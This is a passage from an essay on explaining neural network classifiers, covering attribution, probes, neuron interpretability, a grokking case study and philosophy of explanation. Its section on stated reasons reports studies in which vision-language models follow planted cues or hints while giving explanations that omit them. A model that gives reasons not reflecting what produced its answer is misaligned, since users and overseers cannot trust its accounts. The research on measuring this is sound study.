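where v is the output when only the parts in brackets are present. For the earlier example of a network that gives 0.7 points for snow on either side or both, the result is 0.7 − 0.7 − 0.7 + 0 = −0.7. The minus sign means that the two patches duplicate each other, so someone who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network ignores snow.

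To avoid testing every combination of pixels, Mehrotra and colleagues look for pairs in which changing one pixel alters the network's sensitivity to the other, and build larger groups from those pairs. Their method can still pick up shortcuts, and a person still has to decide what the pixels in a group have in common.

### Concepts as directions

Some properties, such as a gorilla's sex, are hard to edit in a photograph. An alternative is to edit the network's embedding of the photograph, which requires finding how the embedding represents that property.

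The usual method is a probe, a simple linear classifier trained on embeddings. A researcher collects pictures with and without a given property and fits a list of weights t so that t · x is high for embeddings x of pictures with the property and low for the rest. The list t is a direction in embedding space, and moving an embedding along it should represent more of the property.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, which is weaker than showing that the network uses it. Suppose the miniature network's last layer received a third number, for tail length, and gave it a weight of zero. A probe could read the tail length perfectly, but no change to it would ever alter the label. To find out whether the network uses a property, one has to intervene, by changing the embedding along the direction and letting the rest of the network run:

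x′ = x + αt

where α sets the strength of the change.

Nolting and colleagues did both with a network that recognises individual gorillas. They started from DINOv3, a large pretrained image model, and a collection of 45,232 photographs. Training made the network's representations of the same gorilla more similar and those of different gorillas less similar, without using any labels for sex or age. A probe could still tell males from females among gorillas it had never seen. Given one photograph of each sex, it ranked them correctly 91% of the time at the best layer, and it did the same for adults and non-adults 89% of the time. Even a probe trained on one photograph per gorilla, 46 in all, separated the sexes well.

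The intervention suits the question of similarity unusually well because the output they measured was a similarity judgement. They removed all other photographs of the gorilla in question, then identified the most similar remaining gorilla by majority among the five nearest photographs. Pushing the embedding towards the opposite sex in a middle layer changed the sex of the chosen gorilla in 24% of cases, compared with less than 4% when they pushed equally hard in random directions. Sex is therefore one of the respects in which this network treats gorillas as alike.

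The comparison with random directions matters because pushing an embedding hard enough in any direction will change the output. With stronger pushes, nearly all the embeddings ended up further from their nearest neighbour than 99% of ordinary embeddings are from theirs, so the changed answers meant little. At the strength that gave 24%, fewer than 1% of the embeddings ended up that far away.

The probe predicted age almost as well as sex, but moving embeddings towards the opposite age group had a substantial effect only after many had left the normal range. Nolting and colleagues think this is because gorillas of the same age group form tighter clusters, which is plausible. Still, despite the similar probe results, the evidence that the network uses age was quite different from the evidence that it uses sex.

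A direction can also have more than one meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction in a language model that had four effects at four strengths, one for each of four unrelated tasks. A tester who tried only one strength would have confidently given the direction a misleading name. Hewitt also found two directions that each worked for their own task but, when added together, produced a third, unrelated behaviour. He used an optimiser to search for these directions, so they show that such cases are possible, not how common they are.

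Some properties lie on a surface or a circle rather than along a line. According to Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks*, image models represent colours on smooth surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness, and other networks represent the months of the year on a circle.

### Tracing a concept back to training images

Once a concept has a direction, we can ask which training images that direction came from. Nolting and colleagues used the formula for representer points to split their probe into contributions from training photographs.

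Young adult males, called blackbacks, appeared about four times as often among the photographs that contributed most as they did in the training set. This makes sense because blackbacks are hard to tell from adult females, and the boundary between male and female depends most on the cases near it. The typical silverbacks that a person would pick to illustrate "male" contributed relatively little.

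They also removed each gorilla image in turn and refitted the probe. No removal changed the ranking score by more than 0.016, and removing some of the top contributors improved it. Here too, an image's contribution differed from the effect of retraining without it.

However, this traces only the probe, the few hundred weights that the researchers refitted on top of a finished network. DINOv3 already separated the sexes about as well before it was trained on these gorillas, so it learned the distinction mostly from its original training images, which the split doesn't cover.

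In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), Konz, Godfrey and colleagues found the 10,000 training images most responsible for a concept, removed them and retrained the network. The concept stayed in the same place in the network. It didn't depend on the examples that an explanation would have named, just as a label supported by hundreds of images doesn't.

The gorilla study comes closest to filling in the miniature example's table for a real network. The researchers took pairs of photographs, one new and one from training, and traced the contribution back to the pixels of both. It was usually concentrated on the face and on anatomy that differs between the sexes. When a female was nursing an infant, it often fell on the infant too. An infant is good evidence that an adult is female, but a probe that relies on infants may fail for females without one. Painting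 out the infants and running the probe again would show whether it relies on them.

### Reading neurons, learned features and circuits

A probe finds only the properties that a researcher has thought to label. Examining the network's own parts can reveal others. The obvious part to start with is the neuron, a single number in a layer, computed from the previous layer.

To interpret a neuron, researchers usually look at the pictures that activate it most strongly, or have a program construct a picture that does. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks*, for example, describes a neuron in CLIP that responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Such a neuron helps to explain how CLIP can label a drawing that looks unlike any of its training photographs. OpenAI's researchers could readily interpret most of the neurons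 in one version of CLIP, but they say that studying single neurons can't fully explain the model's behaviour.

Other neurons were harder to interpret, such as one in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) took such cases to mean that individual neurons are not a natural unit for people to study. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than properties to represent uses each neuron for several unrelated properties.

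Packing is possible because the properties' directions don't have to be at right angles. Three properties can share two neurons if their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only one property is present, its dot product is 1 with its own direction and −0.5 with each of the others, so setting negative numbers to zero recovers it exactly. When several are present at once, they interfere with each other.

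Sparse autoencoders try to undo the packing. An autoencoder of this kind is a second network that rewrites an embedding x as a sum of many possible directions dₖ, of which only a few are active at a time:

x ≈ b + Σ aₖdₖ

The amounts aₖ can't be negative. Training keeps the sum close to x while penalising the total of the aₖ, which pushes most of them to zero. Each direction is a learned feature, which researchers interpret as they would a neuron. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied this method to the early layers of InceptionV1, where researchers had already found neurons that detect curves at various angles, but none for certain angles. The method found detectors for some of the missing angles and split some mixed neurons into simpler parts.

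Learned features need the same checks as heat maps. Features from autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also get good scores on the usual summary measures, so a good score doesn't prove that the features reflect anything the network learned.

A circuit shows how such parts work together. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues traced a car detector in InceptionV1 to neurons in the previous layer that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. The window neuron's weights are positive in the upper part of the detector's field and negative in the lower part, and the wheel neuron's weights are the reverse, so the detector responds to windows above wheels. This is a much more specific answer than "it looks like these other cars", and it implies that an upside-down car should score lower.

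The strongest check on an explanation of a circuit is to rebuild the circuit from it. Cammarata and colleagues later set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, using only their account of how it worked, and the handmade neurons responded to curves much as the originals did.

The names people give to neurons and features are less reliable than these circuits. A name usually comes from the top examples, which show only when a neuron responds most strongly, not what it does to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a language-model neuron that makes the word "John" more likely, both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John". *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability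 Techniques* describes the opposite problem, a feature with a precise name, "God", that turned out to respond to many kinds of vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

### The dispute over single neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had given up on neurons too soon, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He looked again at the neuron that responds to cats and cars and saw that the pictures share a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that the neuron responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

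Researchers had overlooked this similarity for years, even with the top examples in front of them. They saw cats and cars because people sort pictures by what is in them, but the network had grouped the pictures by something else. This reading may be a little too simple, though. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata later revised the essay to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

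Cammarata blames much of the confusion on InceptionV1's design. He trained versions with newer architectural improvements on the same data, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that begin with one pattern and branch out into related ones during training. For example, a neuron in a language model that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

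His other figures, and nearly all of the later evidence, concern language models. Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative sides of its activity. He estimates that in one language model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand 2% to 4% of them. He warns that these estimates depend on how one counts weak activity and what one treats as a single job.

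A 2023 OpenAI project of Cammarata's had counted only 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, but *I Can See Everything* points out that this figure is not directly comparable because it came from another model, GPT-2 XL. When Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with newer tools, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. That comparison at least uses the same model, and the change is still very large.

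Two papers in November tested neurons by intervening on them. Shone and Dunlap, who worked with Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the older finding that a neuron may respond to unrelated inputs, since it may add different concepts in different contexts. They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but that those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

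Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied in a newer Qwen model, then tested the descriptions:

- Another model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activity with values simulated from its description, they recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.
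- The agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments.

These tests are better than asking whether a description sounds right, because a wrong description would fail them. However, telling a neuron's passages from random text is fairly easy, and the simulation covers only strong activity. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

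Critics mostly question how much can be concluded from this evidence. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and that several of his examples still seem to mix meanings. Nanda also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete understanding, because neurons may have different effects in combination.

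The number of neurons is also a problem. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations with only a 2.9% increase in the model's loss. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that this still leaves 320 neurons in each layer for every word or word fragment. Across 23 models, larger models needed more neurons to stay within the same loss, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

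Some of the disagreement may be about which part of the network to examine. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects packing in the channel that carries information between layers, where it is needed much more, but not in the neurons. If that is right, neurons could be fairly clean while embeddings are not. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons were as sparse a basis as learned features for tracing circuits, which also suggests that using neurons loses less than many researchers had thought.

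I expect most neurons in these models to have a main role that can be described, given how well the descriptions predict. Knowing those roles is still far from enough to explain why a model gave a label.

Explaining why a network called one photograph "wolf" would require descriptions of hundreds or thousands of active neurons and an account of how they combined. The recent evidence for image classifiers is also much more limited, because it comes mainly from InceptionV1 and Cammarata's retrained versions of it.

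### A network that learned a rule

Researchers can explain almost completely how a few very small networks work. The best known of these learn modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On an ordinary clock, 7 + 8 = 3, because 15 is 3 more than 12. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies addition on a clock with 113 positions. The researchers trained a small one-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network is a classifier with 113 labels, one for each possible answer.

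The network soon got all its training pairs right while failing on most others, as if it had memorised them. After thousands more training steps, it began to answer nearly all the unseen pairs correctly. The researchers then worked out how. The network places each number a on a circle, as the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It combines the positions of the two numbers by multiplying them, as in the school formula

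cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and gives every possible answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c))

This score is highest, at 1, when c is the correct answer. With only one value of k, the answers next to the correct one score almost as high, so the network adds up the scores for several values. The network they studied most closely used five.

An ordinary clock needs only two to show the idea. For 7 + 8, with 12 in place of 113, the scores are:

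| Answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Interventions support this account. Removing the five chosen frequencies from the network's calculations ruined its answers, while removing the other frequencies did not make them worse. A sum of five cosines also accounted for about 95% of the variation in the logits.

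A list of similar examples would be a poor substitute for the formula, which shows what the network will answer for a pair it has never seen, and why. The pairs closest to (7, 8) in the ordinary sense are (6, 8), (7, 7), (7, 9) and (8, 8). Their answers are 2, 2, 4 and 4, whereas the answer for (7, 8) is 3. A better measure of similarity, taken from inside the trained network, might pick out pairs such as (1, 2), (4, 11) and (6, 9), which all have the answer 3. Someone who already knows about clocks could guess the rule from these pairs, but the list doesn't include it and would look much the same for a network that had memorised every pair.

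Even this explanation applies only to particular networks. Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that small changes to a network's design can lead it to learn a different procedure for the same task, averaging the two positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. Both kinds of network give the right answers, so researchers could tell them apart only by looking inside.

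## Reasons that a model states in words

Many models can now generate a reason for a label in words, such as "because of its pointed muzzle" for a photograph labelled "wolf". Most people who want to know why the photograph got that label will ask the model rather than look inside the network. The stated reason is easy to understand and may be right, but it is also the output of a network, so it needs explaining as much as the label does.

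### Where the words come from

One way to get such sentences is to train a separate text generator on people's explanations. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, did this for a program that plays Frogger, an arcade game about crossing a busy road and a river. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played and matched the remarks to particular moves, which gave 225 pairs. From these they wrote a grammar that could produce many similar sentences. They then trained a network to produce a suitable sentence from a move and the state of the game before and after it.

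None of the generator's inputs describes how the program chose the move. Suppose one program moves right because it calculates that this leads to the highest score, and another because it always moves right on its third turn. If the game looks the same, the generator will give the same reason for both moves, for example that there was a gap in the traffic. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences need not reflect the real decision process. In their experiment, 53 people compared three robots that made identical moves. They were most satisfied with the one that gave human-sounding reasons, and least satisfied with the one that showed only numerical values.

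Grimsley objects in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence* that such sentences describe how a decision could have come about, rather than how it did, and that if one black box is used to explain another, both still need explaining. The second objection doesn't apply to the system's successor, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), in which the player used a table of learned values for each move in each situation. The true reason for a move, that it had the highest value in the table, was easy to state.

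Today a single vision-language model often produces both the label and the reason. It is a language model with an added network that converts pictures into a form the language model can process. It writes both "wolf" and "because of its pointed muzzle" one word or word fragment at a time. This improves on the Frogger arrangement because the label and the reason come from the same weights and the same picture. But training usually rewards text that resembles what people write, or text that ends in a correct answer. Neither reward requires the stated reason to match what produced the label.

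People often mention the muzzle when they describe a wolf, and rarely mention the snow at the bottom of the photograph, so a model is likely to mention the muzzle whether or not it affected the label. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) describes cases in which the underlying language model's predictions dominate the output even though the image contradicts them.

The weighted sum over training examples applies to each word of a stated reason as much as to the label, so the reason can itself be a product of similarity to explanations that people have written. As with labels, this doesn't make the reason wrong, but the reason would sound convincing even if it were.

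### Planting a cue

One way to test a model's stated reason is to plant a cue that changes the answer and see whether the reason mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this with language models in 2023. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi extended the test to vision-language models in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025). They used 100 questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, and added cues such as a written hint, an asterisk beside one answer or a thicker box around one object. Each cue pointed to the right answer in one version of a question and to the wrong answer in another. GPT-4.1 judged whether the model's written reasoning relied on the cue, dismissed it or didn't mention it.

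Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, named the cue far more often than other models, which almost never did. Even so, they named written hints more often than visual ones and hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box. Some explanations also contradicted themselves. One described a refrigerator as smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. A reader can notice such a contradiction without knowing about the cue.

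Balasubramanian and colleagues also used two classification tasks whose cues were already in the data. One is much like the wolves in snow: the model has to tell water birds from land birds, which usually appear in front of a matching background. In the other, it has to tell whether a celebrity's hair is blond, which is more common among the women in the collection. These are the results for four of the 12 models:

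| Model | Accuracy on birds, usual / unusual background | Reasoning relied on background | Accuracy on hair, usual / unusual for gender | Reasoning relied on gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93% / 34% | 67% | 91% / 88% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 97% / 49% | 41% | 94% / 88% | 0% |
| QVQ-72B | 96% / 62% | 88% | 93% / 85% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% / 90% | 70% | 92% / 87% | 0% |

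Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models name a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. That fits the idea that models state the reasons people would accept, since a birdwatcher might well mention the water but few people would explain a hair colour by gender. The hair result is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the gaps in accuracy are small and the two groups contain different photographs, so blond men may simply be harder to classify. If gender changed few labels, the reasoning could have omitted its influence in only a few cases.

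A model can also name a cue and still follow it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the colour of a shape in each of 50 pictures that it had previously got right. When they added marks endorsing a wrong answer, the model gave that answer 44 times, and 40 of those explanations did not mention the marks. When they also added a written hint for the same wrong answer, the model gave it 49 times. Of those 49 explanations, 35 mentioned only the hint and six mentioned neither cue. Someone who counted only the errors where the model mentioned neither cue would think it had improved, although it was wrong more often and most of its explanations still left out the marks.

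On 40 matched pictures with both cues, asking the model to describe its evidence and mention any cues reduced the silent errors from six to zero, but the total number of errors stayed at 39.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also ran small trials on commercial models available in late 2026. GPT-6 Luna gave the endorsed wrong answer to 19 of 22 questions about the style or similarity of pictures, and never mentioned a cue. It gave the endorsed answer for none of 48 recoloured photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave the endorsed answer for 20 of 42 coloured shapes, and mentioned a cue every time. Newer models can still follow a cue without mentioning it, but these samples are too small to rank the models.

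### Changing what the reason names

If a model's explanation for answering "doctor" is that the photograph shows a stethoscope, a tester can check that explanation by replacing the stethoscope with headphones and asking again. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) automated this test for 120 questions about photographs. A language model picked out the property that the explanation named, and an image editor changed it. An explanation scored 1 if the language model judged that the new answer and the new explanation both fitted the change, and 0 otherwise. The average scores for five models ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

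About a third of the explanations failed even for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the exact figures depend on the judge. When Ding and colleagues used Qwen3-235B as the judge instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash's score fell to 0.555. They did not rescore the other models, so its lead may not be real. An explanation also isn't always wrong when the answer stays the same after someone removes the feature it cites. A man in a white coat may still be a doctor without his stethoscope, just as snow on the right of a picture can keep the score for "wolf" high after someone removes the snow on the left.

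The failure is clearer when the stated reason includes a prediction. In an example from *CAuSE* (2025), a model labelled an image offensive and stated that a particular edit would make it inoffensive. When the researchers made the edit, the label stayed the same.

### Reasons before and after the label

One might expect a reason written before the label to be more faithful, because the model can use it to reach the label. Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, found the opposite. They removed one object from each of about 5,300 pictures and measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers moved:

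shift = ½ × Σ |pₖ − p′ₖ|

Here pₖ is the probability of answer k with the object present, and p′ₖ is its probability with the object gone. If the probabilities go from 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the shift is 0.3. A faithful explanation should mention an object mainly when removing it causes a large shift, so the researchers calculated the correlation between shifts and mentions. These are the averages for eight models:

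| Task | Reason after the answer | Reason before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of four answers to a question | 0.303 | 0.200 |
| Decide whether a sentence fits the picture, contradicts it or neither | 0.264 | 0.129 |

Reasons given afterwards did better for every model on both tasks, but all the correlations are weak.

Part of the gap may be noise. To check this on one model, Menzat and colleagues had the image editor redraw 500 pictures without removing anything. When the reason came first, redrawing alone produced an average shift of 0.079, compared with 0.138 for removing an object. When the answer came first, the shifts were 0.035 and 0.096. Writing a reason first seems to make the answer less stable, and this random variation lowers a correlation even if the reasons are equally faithful. Plausibility alone could also produce some of the correlation, because a reason that includes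 whatever people would consider relevant will often include something that affected the answer, even if it contains no information about the computation.

Reasoning written first can certainly affect the answer, but it may do so mainly by containing the answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues and replaced the reasoning it had written about them:

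| Text supplied before the final answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The model's reasoning with the cues present | 3 |
| The model's reasoning from the version without cues | 30 |
| Only the answer from the version without cues | 38 |
| Reasoning from the version without cues, with the answer taken out | 1 |

The answer alone worked better than the full reasoning. This doesn't show that visual reasoning is useless, because the text left in the last row was mostly generic.

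### Tying the words to the classifier

Stated reasons name a property, which is an advantage over heat maps and lists of similar images because it gives anyone with an image editor a specific guess to check. Even a reason that fails the check may be useful, since people then know not to rely on that model's explanations for similar pictures.

Training can also make the stated reasons reflect the computation more closely. The reinforcement-learning results suggest this, although those models differed in other respects too. *CAuSE* trains a text generator to follow a particular classifier, so that its explanation changes when the classifier's label does. This does not require the explanation to name what changed the label.

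Another approach is to choose words by their effect on the classifier. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, give the example of a brambling, a kind of finch. Earlier methods, which relied on similarity in CLIP's embedding space, explained the label with "feeding on ground" and "birdseed", which would suit many birds. Their own method, FaithTrace, uses CLIP to find the direction v, of length 1, that moves the classifier's embedding z towards a phrase. It then calculates how steeply the label's logit g rises in that direction:

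influence = ∇g(z) · v

For the brambling, this selected "orange mottled plumage".

In the miniature example, suppose that "snow" and "pointed muzzle" correspond exactly to the two numbers. The new image at (1, 1) is equally similar to both phrases, so similarity can't rank them. Cosine similarity depends only on the proportions of the two numbers, so the direction towards "snow" is (0.71, −0.71). The logit's slopes are 1.2 and 0.4, which gives "snow" an influence of 0.57 and "pointed muzzle" an influence of −0.57. The method correctly ranks snow first, but it makes the muzzle look like evidence against "wolf" even though it adds 0.4 to the logit. This side effect should usually be smaller in embeddings with hundreds of numbers.

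On ResNet-50, moving towards FaithTrace's top phrase lowered the logit in 3.6% of cases, compared with 25.4% for the best earlier method. Part of this advantage is expected, because FaithTrace selects phrases by the same quantity. Its candidate phrases come from a language model and a vision-language model, so it can't produce phrases for properties that people seldom write about, such as JPEG compression.

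### Predicting through words

A more drastic solution is to make the label depend on the words. One model turns the picture into text, and another chooses the label from that text. Researchers expected this to be inaccurate because putting a picture into words loses information, as *Reading Is Believing* (2024) notes.

The text may also stop explaining the label. In *Seeing in Words* (2023), a system of this kind described a soldier with a machine gun as "rifle gun rifle rifle", little more than the label repeated. In *Explanation Bottleneck Models*, Yamaguchi and Nishida (2024) kept the text readable by penalising differences from what a pretrained text model would write. But their final classifier also receives image features, so the label can depend on information that isn't in the text.

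Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, closed that route. An existing vision-language model writes three to five captions for each picture, and a program replaces class names and broader category names with phrases like "the object". A text classifier then sees only the captions and averages its logits over them. Its accuracy is now close to that of models that use image features on some collections, but well behind on others:

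| Collection | Captions only | Best image-based rival in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.4% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.1% | 92.5% |
| 200 bird species | 76.9% | 86.7% |
| 101 kinds of food | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| 102 kinds of flower | 84.2% | 99.2% |
| ImageNet | 73.9% | 83.7% |

The competing methods also predict through concepts that people can name, but they use various underlying vision models, so the gaps don't measure precisely how much using captions hurts performance.

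People can edit the captions and see the label change. For the 20 bird species that the classifier most often got wrong, adding one phrase typical of the correct species raised accuracy from 41.7% to 55.5%. This confirms that the words affect the label, as they must in this design. But the phrase would probably help even if the bird in the photograph lacked the feature it describes.

The same weakness could affect the captions. A vision-language model that recognises a brambling might write "orange plumage" because people write that about bramblings, even if the photograph hardly shows it. Removing the bird's name would not prevent this. The classifier would still base its label on the caption, but the caption would describe the picture poorly. Cagliyan and colleagues also point out that their design can't explain an existing vision model, so it is useful only to someone willing to replace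 that model.

A related design for language models uses named concepts instead of sentences. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B, whose output passes through about 33,000 concepts and an unnamed remainder. The logit for each possible next word is exactly the sum of their contributions. The model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller test models, the share of the prediction that went through named concepts grew with training computation. The remainder's contribution is still unnamed, and the sum doesn't show why a concept was active.

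## Whether similarity to examples explains or justifies a label

Suppose the miniature network labels the new image at (1, 1) "wolf", and its developer points to wolves A and B and says, "The network labelled it wolf because it resembles these wolves." The image does resemble them, and both wolves helped shape the weights. Whether this explains the label depends on what an explanation must do, and philosophers of science disagree about that.

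### Resemblance as a predictor

Carl Hempel, whose account of explanation dominated in the mid-twentieth century, held that people explain an event by deriving it from general laws and particular facts. Here the developer can derive the label "wolf" from the law that this network gives that label to every picture within 2 units of wolf A, and the fact that the new image is 1 unit away. In a real network, such a law might hold only over tiny distances between pictures, since changes too small to see can alter the label.

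But a sound derivation may not explain its conclusion. In a counterexample from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, a man regularly takes contraceptive pills and does not become pregnant. This follows from the fact that no man who takes them becomes pregnant, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Salmon therefore required an explanatory factor to change the probability of the outcome even when the other relevant factors are known. A falling barometer, for example, raises the probability of a storm, but not once the air pressure is known.

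Resemblance to wolf A is like the barometer. Pictures closer to wolf A get "wolf" more often, but someone who knows a picture's snow and muzzle numbers learns nothing more about its label from the distance. The distance alone doesn't determine the label either. Pictures at (−1, 1) and (5, 1) are both 3 units from wolf A, but the first has a logit of −0.8 and gets "husky", while the second has a logit of 6.4 and gets "wolf".

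In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez makes the related point that showing only that a label was probable does not explain it. A reliable cat detector will very probably label a picture of a cat "cat", but saying so only repeats that the detector is reliable.

### Causes near and far

Causal accounts ask what would have happened if something had been different. Chockler and Halpern apply a definition of this kind to image classifiers. A set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if changing those facts would have prevented it, perhaps with some other facts held as they were, and if no smaller set would do. An explanation is relative to the situations that the person asking considers possible. A set of facts explains an outcome if

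1. making the facts true produces the outcome in every one of those situations
2. at least one of the facts is part of an actual cause in every situation where the facts and the outcome both hold
3. no smaller set of facts meets these conditions
4. the facts and the outcome occur together in at least one of the situations.

Suppose that the snow number can be any whole number from −2 to 2 and the muzzle number can be 0, 1 or 2. A snow number of 1 then explains "wolf", because it guarantees a logit of at least 1.2, and changing it to −2 would always produce "husky". A muzzle number of 1 does not explain it, because the label is "husky" when the snow number is −1. But if bare ground is impossible and the snow number can only be 0, 1 or 2, either number is enough for "wolf" on its own, and both count as explanations.

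"Resemblance to wolf A" is harder to fit into this definition because there is more than one way to change it. Moving the new image further from wolf A could mean removing snow, which lowers the logit, or adding a lot of snow, which raises the logit. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines described the same problem with total cholesterol in 2004. Raising total cholesterol can help or harm a patient's heart, depending on which kind of cholesterol goes up, so the total has no single effect.

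The developer's explanation works better as a claim about training, because someone can remove wolf A and train again. After one training step, wolves A and B have each added 0.6 to the new image's logit and husky D has added 0.4. Removing both wolves would leave a logit of 0.4, so the label would still be "wolf" unless husky D were removed too. By Chockler and Halpern's definition, the actual cause is the presence of all three images, and each image on its own counts as an explanation. This supports the claim that wolf A explains the label, but it equally supports the same claim about husky D, which the new image does not resemble.

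The training images are also earlier in the causal chain than the snow. The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. When a visitor rings a doorbell, pressing the button is the triggering cause. The electrician's wiring is the structuring cause, since it explains why pressing the button rings a bell instead of switching on a light. The training images are structuring causes because they explain why snow raises this network's score for "wolf". The snow in the new image, acting through the finished weights, is the triggering cause. If someone asks why the bell rang just now, an answer about the electrician's work is true, but it would be equally true for every other visitor.

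Lists of similar images obscure this difference because the developer would show different wolves for a different photograph. This makes the training images seem like part of the network's computation, but the network did not retrieve them when it ran.

### The full mechanism

Other philosophers hold that explaining something means describing the parts of a system and how they work together to produce it. Similarity to training examples describes the mechanism of a nearest-neighbour classifier quite well, but a neural network's mechanism consists of weights and layers.

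Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that even a very long list of all the weights and calculations behind a network's label would explain it, because a complicated explanation is still an explanation. Páez disagrees, but one of his objections is unconvincing. He argues that nobody can verify which weights produced a label, since many different sets of weights would fit the training data equally well. That shows only that the data don't determine the weights. An engineer can still read them from the file the program uses.

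He also argues that a network contains no real causal process, because its operations are mathematical and nobody can match them to events in the computer's circuits. But changing a stored weight can change the label, and on most accounts of causation that makes the weight a cause.

His objection that the list would not help anyone is stronger. Because each layer is nonlinear, the effect of one input depends on all the others, so someone who had read every weight still couldn't say how the snow affected the label. Anyone can follow the developer's explanation, but it describes no mechanism. An explanation based on circuits, such as the one that detects windows above wheels, falls between these two, but researchers have worked out few circuits.

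### Explanations that are only true enough

Perhaps no useful explanation of a network can be entirely accurate. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that explanations of opaque models must be wrong, because a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself. She concluded that people should not use opaque models for high-stakes decisions. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that scientists have never required strict fidelity and deliberate distortions are common in the natural sciences. For example, the ideal gas law treats molecules as points that exert no forces on each other, but it predicts tyre pressure well.

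Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends after-the-fact explanations of networks by arguing that a simple model that stands in for a complex one can be an idealisation instead of a mere rationalisation. *Idealization and Explainable AI* gives the corresponding standard that a good explanation puts the people concerned in a position to understand why the system made its decision. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly argues that researchers can have justified understanding within limited approximations, even if a complete and true explanation is out of reach.

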